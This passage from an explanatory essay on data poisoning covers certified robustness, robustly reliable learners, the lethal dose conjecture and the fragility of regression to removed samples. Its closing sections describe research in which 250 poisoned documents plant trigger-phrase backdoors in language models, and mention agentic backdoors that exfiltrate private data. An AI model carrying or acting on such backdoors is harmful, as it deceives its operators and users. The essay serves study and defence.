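The circles and the rare kinds are both distributions chosen to be difficult. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a linear classifier can withstand a fixed share of bad data, because the attacker has to tilt the plane as far as the applicant and relabel everyone in between. Gao and colleagues found that this share shrinks like 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions, with enough data, they could certify correct answers for about 99% of inputs when the attacker replaces 0.002% of the examples.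 An attacker who relabels 20% can make at least 99% of the answers wrong. The true threshold lies between those two shares.

### When no rule is always right

No rule fits real loan data perfectly, because two applicants with the same description may turn out differently. This is why the leaves hold mixed labels. Theorists call this the agnostic case, and write OPT for the error of the best rule in the class. They usually aim for an error of OPT plus a small amount. Hanneke and colleagues achieved an error of a constant times OPT plus a constant times ηd, and proved that no deterministic learner can reduce the constant multiplying OPT below two.

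For example, suppose half of all applicants in a single large leaf deserve approval, and the bank has 5,020 "approve" labels and 4,980 "refuse" labels there. If an attacker knows that the next applicant deserves approval, he relabels 21 examples, or 0.21% of the data, and the bank refuses her. If she deserves refusal, he does nothing and the bank approves her. The bank is wrong every time, while a fixed answer would be wrong only half the time. Any deterministic method that learns from labels has a tipping point like this, and a typical sample of n examples from a population at that point is only around √n changes away from either answer.

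The example depends on the sudden jump from "approve" to "refuse". If a rule instead approved at random, with probability equal to the approval share, the 21 relabellings would lower that probability only from 50.2% to 49.99%. But if 90% of applicants deserve approval, this random rule is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 10% for always approving. In 2022, Hanneke and colleagues left open how much randomness can help in the agnostic case. In the realisable case, their lower bound also covers randomised learners, so randomness can improve only the constant.

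### Accurate models were easier to attack

Gao and colleagues tested targeted attacks on several kinds of model, using the 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of MNIST. The flip distance is easy to compute exactly for nearest-neighbour methods. When K neighbours vote, the number of training examples an attacker must replace is half the gap in votes between the top two labels, rounded up. If 70 of 100 neighbours vote "7" and 20 vote "1", 25 replacements produce a tie, which Gao and colleagues count as a success for the attacker.

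The number of replacements or insertions needed grew almost in proportion to K, but accuracy without an attack fell slightly. Deletions were much less effective, probably because the next nearest neighbour takes the place of the one removed and often has the same label. With a large K, accuracy stayed at around 80% when the attacker could replace 100 training examples for each test image. Bagging did better. Jia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 changes.

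No efficient attack is known to be the best against logistic regression or the three kinds of neural network tested. The experiments used a simple attack that adds copies of the test image, labelled with the model's second choice, to the training data. The models that were most accurate on clean data tended to lose the most accuracy under this attack. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly will also fit the added copies. A better attack may exist, so these models could be less robust than they appeared in the experiments.

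Two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and a penalty on large parameters, improved accuracy on clean data but reduced it under attack. Such a penalty guarantees stability for convex losses, but this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

### From unchanged to correct

The certificates so far guarantee that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that also guarantees correctness. It returns an answer together with a level η, and the answer is correct as long as the true rule belongs to the chosen class and the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the data.

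If the attacker changed at most a share η of the examples, the true rule disagrees with at most that share of the bank's data. The bank doesn't know which rule is true, but it can consider every rule in the class that disagrees with no more than a share η of the data. If all these rules approve the applicant, approval is correct.

In practice, the learner trains twice for each applicant, once forcing the rule to approve her and once forcing it to refuse her. It can force each decision by adding enough copies of her record to the data with that label. Suppose that with 1,000 records, the best rule that approves her makes 10 mistakes and the best rule that refuses her makes 40. The learner approves her, and this answer is correct if at most 39 records are corrupt. If both rules make the same number of mistakes, the learner abstains.

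An attacker can't make this learner give a wrong answer whose guarantee covers the number of records he can corrupt, but he can make it abstain. Suppose the true rule fits the clean data perfectly, and the closest rule that gives the opposite answer gets 40 records wrong. If he relabels 20 of those, each rule gets 20 wrong. Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this. The altered data could have come from either rule with 20 corruptions, so any learner that answered would be wrong in one of the two cases. Their learner is optimal because it abstains only when the data are ambiguous in this way.

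How often the learner has to abstain depends on how many rules stay close to the true one. Balcan and colleagues consider linear classifiers with inputs spread evenly over a nine-dimensional ball and 1% of the data poisoned. They calculate that a large enough dataset gives guaranteed answers for over 80% of inputs. In their example, the share of inputs without a guarantee is at most π√d × 0.021, where d is the number of dimensions, so in 100 dimensions the same bound ensures guaranteed answers for only about a third of inputs.

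The guarantee depends heavily on the condition that the true rule belongs to the class. Apply the method to the two-leaf tree, with a class of rules that give one answer per leaf. Approving the first leaf means at least 47 + 10 = 57 mistakes, and refusing it means at least 53 + 10 = 63. The learner approves, with a guarantee that this is correct if at most 62 of the 200 labels are corrupt. Yet changing four labels flips the prediction. The guarantee seems so strong because it counts all 57 disagreements as corruption, when most are presumably real differences between applicants that the tree can't tell apart. Balcan and colleagues also have a version for the agnostic case, where an attacker can cause a mistake only if every rule with a low error would have made the same mistake.

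A very flexible class causes the opposite problem. If two rules both fit the data perfectly but disagree about the applicant, the learner must abstain even when no records have been poisoned. A class that can fit any labels contains two such rules for every new applicant. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this by measuring how complex or unnatural each rule is. For a given number b of poisoned records, their learner returns an answer and two levels of complexity. Some rule at the lower level gives that answer and makes at most b mistakes. Any rule that gives the opposite answer with at most b mistakes has at least the higher level of complexity. The answer is therefore correct if at most b records are poisoned and the true rule's complexity is below the higher level.

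For example, suppose the bank looks only at income and measures a rule's complexity by how many times it switches between "refuse" and "approve" as income rises. Its records have refusals at 10, 20 and 30 thousand dollars and approvals at 40, 50 and 60 thousand. A new applicant earns 55 thousand.

| Poisoned records allowed | Fewest switches that approve her | Fewest switches that refuse her | Result |
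|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Approve, if the true rule has fewer than 3 switches |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Approve, if the true rule has fewer than 2 switches |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Abstain |

If no records are poisoned, only a strange rule would refuse the applicant with an income of 55, since it must also approve people with incomes of 50 and 60. If one record may be false, it could be the approval at 60, and a rule that approves only middling incomes could fit the other records and refuse her. If two may be false, they could be the approvals at 40 and 50, and a rule that approves incomes of 57 and above would fit the rest and refuse her.

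Blum and Saless proved that no learner of this kind can settle more cases than theirs. Their learner generally has to solve a new optimisation problem for every applicant, but for some measures of complexity they found algorithms that are faster than retraining the model. The complexity measure can also depend on the applicant. For example, it can count a rule as unnatural if its boundary passes very close to her. Someone at the bank still has to decide how complex the true rule could plausibly be. They can't work this out from the data, because a sufficiently complex rule can fit the data and give the applicant either answer.

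## Whether to plan for the worst change or a typical one

Four well-chosen relabellings in the 53–47 leaf always change its answer from "approve" to "refuse". If chance picks the four labels instead, the answer changes only when all four are "approve" labels, because relabelling a "refuse" example would undo one of the other changes. The probability of that is

(53/100) × (52/99) × (51/98) × (50/97) ≈ 0.075,

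or about one in thirteen. If the four can fall anywhere among the tree's 200 training examples, it is 0.45%.

The table shows how often relabelling some of the 100 labels in a leaf flips its answer.

| Labels changed | 53–47 leaf, chosen | 53–47 leaf, random | 90–10 leaf, chosen | 90–10 leaf, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always | 7.5% | Never | Never |
| 10 | Always | 21% | Never | Never |
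| 41 | Always | 38% | Always | 0.4% |
| 50 | Always | 50% | Always | 37% |

Whatever the margin, random relabelling has to change about half of the labels in a leaf before the prediction is as likely to flip as not, and by then the labels carry no information. The flip distance alone is therefore a poor guide to how much random error it takes to change a prediction.

### Attackers, careless clerks and missing records

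A bank that expects an attacker has to plan for the worst case, because the attacker will pick the four labels that matter. Worst-case planning also covers honest mistakes that follow an unknown pattern. Suppose one clerk recorded some refusals as approvals and never made the opposite mistake. If four of these errors are in the first leaf, correcting them is certain to flip the answer. The figure of 7.5% would be badly wrong, because it assumes that both kinds of label are equally prone to error. Records can also go missing together, for example when one branch fails to send its files. A worst-case guarantee holds for every such pattern within the budget, so the bank doesn't have to guess which one it faces.

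But if the errors are independent, planning for the worst case is far too pessimistic. Suppose each label in the first leaf has a 1% chance of changing. The answer then has about a 0.13% chance of flipping, because that takes at least four changes, nearly all in the same direction. A bank that sent everyone in this leaf to a human reviewer would use a lot of staff time on a very small risk.

Planning for the worst change can also reduce accuracy, as voting over small parts of the data showed, and the resulting guarantees can look much worse than the damage from known attacks. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, give an example from CIFAR-10. A vote of 500 models has a certified accuracy of 0% once an attacker may change 250 of the 50,000 training images (0.5%). The best attack on overall accuracy that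 they knew of used 3% poisoned images and lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to certificates. Even a unanimous vote of 500 models can't certify more than 250 changes, so the method can't score much above zero at that point. The certificate also allows for a different attack on each test image, while the known attack had to use one poisoned dataset for all of them. A better attack may also exist.

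### When removing a few examples should not matter

For least-squares regression, theorists have worked out how much damage the worst removal can do to perfectly good data. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, study how far the coefficients of ordinary least squares (OLS) can move when someone removes the k most damaging of n training examples. They proved that the movement shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided that k becomes a vanishing share of n and the data are well behaved:

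- The examples are independent draws from one population.
- The data have light tails, which means that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution.
- No feature is nearly a combination of the others.
- There are considerably more examples than features.

The true relationship doesn't have to be a straight line. A single coefficient moves by at most the order of (k/n) log(en/k), where e is about 2.718. The first factor is the share of the data removed, and the logarithm comes from choosing the most extreme examples.

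But if k is a fixed share of n, the movement doesn't shrink as n grows, even when the data are clean. Azar and colleagues give a lower bound on this movement under a linear model with normally distributed features. The table applies their formula to the simplest case, a slope with one feature, where the feature and the noise both have a variance of one. Removing k random examples typically moves this slope by about √k/n.

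| Examples | Removed | Standard error of the slope | Typical movement, random removal | Movement, worst removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0008 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

With 10,000 examples, a slope of 0.03 is three standard errors from zero, which most researchers would accept as a real effect. Deleting a well-chosen 1% of the data would still reverse its sign, even though nothing is wrong with any of the records. Such a reversal may just mean that the effect is small and the data are noisy, so it isn't by itself a sign of bad data. Broderick and colleagues explained much of the sensitivity they found in the same way.

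It is more suspicious when removing a handful of records among thousands reverses a large effect. Azar and colleagues proved that this is extremely unlikely with well-behaved data, so when it happens, the data probably violate one of the proof's conditions. They checked this on data from the Mexican cash-transfer programme, using greedy removal to look for the smallest set of households whose removal reverses each estimated effect. They then repeated the search with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so extreme records affect the fit less.

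| Households | Period | Number in the data | Removals that reverse OLS | Removals that reverse the Huber fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 8 | 10,781 | 224 | 570 |
| Not poor | 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor | 9 | 9,489 | 314 | 817 |
| Not poor | 9 | 3,769 | 21 | 124 |
| Poor | 10 | 10,368 | 555 | 1,145 |
| Not poor | 10 | 4,191 | 26 | 162 |

The sets that reversed the OLS results contained households whose recorded consumption was 13 to 33 standard deviations above the average. With tails this heavy, the theorem doesn't apply. The Huber fit gave effects in the same direction, and reversing them took two to six times as many removals, except for one estimate that hadn't been statistically significant in the first place.

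A second dataset failed a different condition. It compares official economic growth with satellite measurements of light at night, using 3,895 observations, one for each country and year. Removing 110 of them reversed the main finding, that autocracies exaggerate their growth. Those 110 came disproportionately from a few countries and from the first and last years of the study, so they weren't independent of one another. The Huber fit withstood more removals, but removing 170 observations still reversed the finding.

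Neither case shows that the records are false. A household can really have consumed that much, and neighbouring years in one country naturally resemble each other. But it helps to know which records a result depends on. If they all come from one country, the relevant test is to remove that country and see whether the result holds. This removal is neither a random deletion nor an arbitrary worst case.

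The theory also applies to single predictions from a linear model, because an applicant's score can change by at most the length of her input vector times the size of the change in the coefficients. But it doesn't give her a certificate, because the general bound contains an unspecified constant and holds only with high probability over the sample.

### The same data with another random seed

For neural networks, a different random seed is another kind of typical change. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each trained model as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Deleting an example shifts this distribution, and one can measure the shift by the change in the score's mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions.

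These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal moved the average prediction the most. Removing the neighbouring point moved the average much less but made the retrained models disagree with each other far more, an effect that comparing only averages would miss. Such a removal could matter to a loan applicant even if her average score stayed above the threshold, because more of the retrained models might score her below it.

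Earlier experiments found that influence functions predict the result of leave-one-out retraining poorly for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute much of this to noise, because deleting one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect compared with changing the seed. Suppose 70% of training runs approve an applicant, and 68% do when one record is removed. With independent seeds, it would take about 4,300 runs with the record and as many without it for this difference to reach two standard errors. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that influence functions can approximate the shifted distribution of training outcomes for networks with many minima, if training runs long enough and settles in one of them.

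Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested this approach directly in *LoRIF*. LoRIF compresses gradients to make influence scores practical to compute for very large models, but the test used GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and only 1,024 training passages. They chose 50 passages at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, all runs had the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. When they removed a passage from its batch, they left the other passages in their original batches.

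They then averaged the effect of each deletion over the seeds and compared it with the influence scores on 487 test passages. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put the 50 deletions in exactly the right order. The scores are clearly better than chance but still a rough guide, even after the averaging. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise in the measured effects, since 50 seeds is not many for such small differences.

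Deleting a chosen group has a more visible effect. Li and colleagues removed the 128 passages that LoRIF ranked as most helpful for a given test passage from the full set of 232,585. This raised the model's perplexity on the test passage, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked passages lowered perplexity by 0.07. These averages cover only ten test passages and three seeds.

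Certificates that fix the seed leave out the variation between training runs. Fixing the seed can also make a prediction look more fragile than it is. A deletion that moves every later example into a different batch can act much like a new seed, so the prediction may flip for reasons that have little to do with the deleted record. To learn whether the records themselves support its decision, the bank should compare the share of training runs that approve the applicant with and without the change.

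### How the safe number grows with the dataset

Bigger datasets make each example matter less on average, but an attacker can choose which examples to change. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that, for each input x, a training set of N examples can withstand at most on the order of N/n chosen changes. Here n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method finds the most likely label of x with at least a fixed probability, say 90%. If the conjecture holds, an attacker who changes on the order of N/n examples on average can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to that of a blind guess, whatever learning method the defender uses.

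If the best method needs 500 clean examples to classify an image, a training set of 50,000 could withstand on the order of 100 insertions and deletions. A method that needs only 50 would raise this to the order of 1,000, and doubling the training set would double either number. Intuitively, with 100 bad examples among 50,000, a random sample of 500 contains one bad example on average, so even the smallest sample sufficient to learn the task may not be clean.

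The paper has proofs for three artificial tasks:

- Inputs form k perfectly separate clusters, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. This takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker can defeat any method by changing a share of the data on the order of 1/k.
- There are m inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise each one. This takes on the order of m examples, and the attacker needs to corrupt only the roughly N/m records of the input he is targeting.
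- Each of k classes is a normally distributed cloud around an unknown centre. Let Δ measure how much closer x is to the centre of its own class than to the next one. The learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ examples, and changing a share of the data on the order of Δ/k defeats it.

The third proof supports the conjecture less well than the first two. It shows that the learner needs *at least* k/Δ examples. If the real requirement is much higher, the proof's attack makes more than N/n changes.

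Noisy labels illustrate this gap. Suppose that 53% of the people in a leaf deserve approval. A majority vote needs about 450 labels to reach the right answer nine times in ten, so with 100,000 labels the conjecture puts the limit on the order of 220 changes. But a split of 53,000 to 47,000 withstands 6,000 deletions, about 27 times as many. An unknown constant in the conjecture could account for that ratio, but the ratio grows without limit as the population approaches an even split. For noisy labels, then, the conjectured limit looks too low even for targeted attacks.

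*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* recommends looking for methods that learn from less data, and this worked well in its experiments. On CIFAR-10, training on automatically altered copies of the images let each model reach the same accuracy with half the data. Deep Partition Aggregation could then split the training data into about twice as many parts and certify predictions against roughly twice as many changes, at a similar certified accuracy. On a dataset of traffic signs, the number of certified changes more than tripled.

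Suya and colleagues raise a different objection, about attacks on a model's overall accuracy. Applying the conjecture to these attacks would mean averaging the safe number over all test inputs. That would overstate the possible damage, because it assumes the attacker can prepare a separate dataset for each input. An attacker who can only insert examples is also weaker than one who can insert and delete them.

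Their experiments with linear classifiers support this. Inserting 3% of poisoned examples raised the error by less than four percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, about nine on the dogs and fish, and more than 30 on a set of emails. They attribute the differences to how far apart the classes are, how widely each class spreads, and how extreme the attacker's examples are allowed to be. A small rise in overall error shouldn't reassure an applicant whom an attacker has singled out, because an attack on her doesn't need to harm anyone else.

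### The same 250 documents in a larger training set

Experiments on language models at first seem to contradict the idea that larger datasets withstand more changes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents.

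The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference either. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

One reason may be that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. But this can't explain why the amount of clean text made so little difference at a fixed model size. A simpler explanation is that ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides almost no evidence about what should follow the trigger. Similarly, a bank with only one record of a rare kind of applicant doesn't get better at judging such applicants by collecting a million records of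 everyone else.

The two results don't conflict, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence and Souly and colleagues trained their models without one. They would conflict only if 250 documents could defeat every defence, however much clean text there was. A vote among models trained on separate parts of the data shows why that is unlikely. Resisting 250 inserted documents takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree beforehand. Splitting the smallest model's 12 billion tokens among them gives each 24 million, while splitting the largest model's 260 billion gives each 520 million. More text therefore makes the defence more feasible, but it is still unattractive because each model would learn from only about one five-hundredth of the original model's text.

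Two papers suggest that the figure of 250 poisoned documents doesn't hold in every setting. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is much simpler than, for example, secretly sending out private data, and that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was far smaller than the leading ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports runs on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in which 250 poisoned documents had no success once the models had gone through the usual later stages of training. Those runs used a single seed each and measured a different kind of behaviour, so they don't refute the earlier finding. They are consistent with another result from Souly and colleagues, that further training on clean text gradually weakens a backdoor.

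Damage to a model's general quality depends instead on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a known share ε of random corruption and compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was close to Cε^a, where C and the exponent a varied with model size and training length.

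They proved that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the training loss is smooth, because a small share ε of bad data moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suggest heavy tails as the reason. In a simplified regression model where the chance of a value above t falls like 1/t³, the exponent is 0.6 if the number of parameters grows with the data, and 1.33 if data are plentiful. Cutting the share of bad data to a hundredth then reduces the damage by a factor of 16 in the first case and 460 in the second, compared with 10,000 for an exponent of 2. Rare extreme values therefore make small amounts of bad data more harmful in this model, much as they made the cash-transfer results depend on a few households.

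A limit on bad text stated as a share of the data can therefore be misleading for a single prediction. Suppose a company lets bad text make up 0.001% of its training data because the effect on average quality is negligible. For documents of the size Souly and colleagues used, that allows about 70 in the smallest model's training set but more than 1,500 in the largest model's. Seventy is fewer than the 100 documents that failed to plant the backdoor, while 1,500 is six times the 250 that succeeded.
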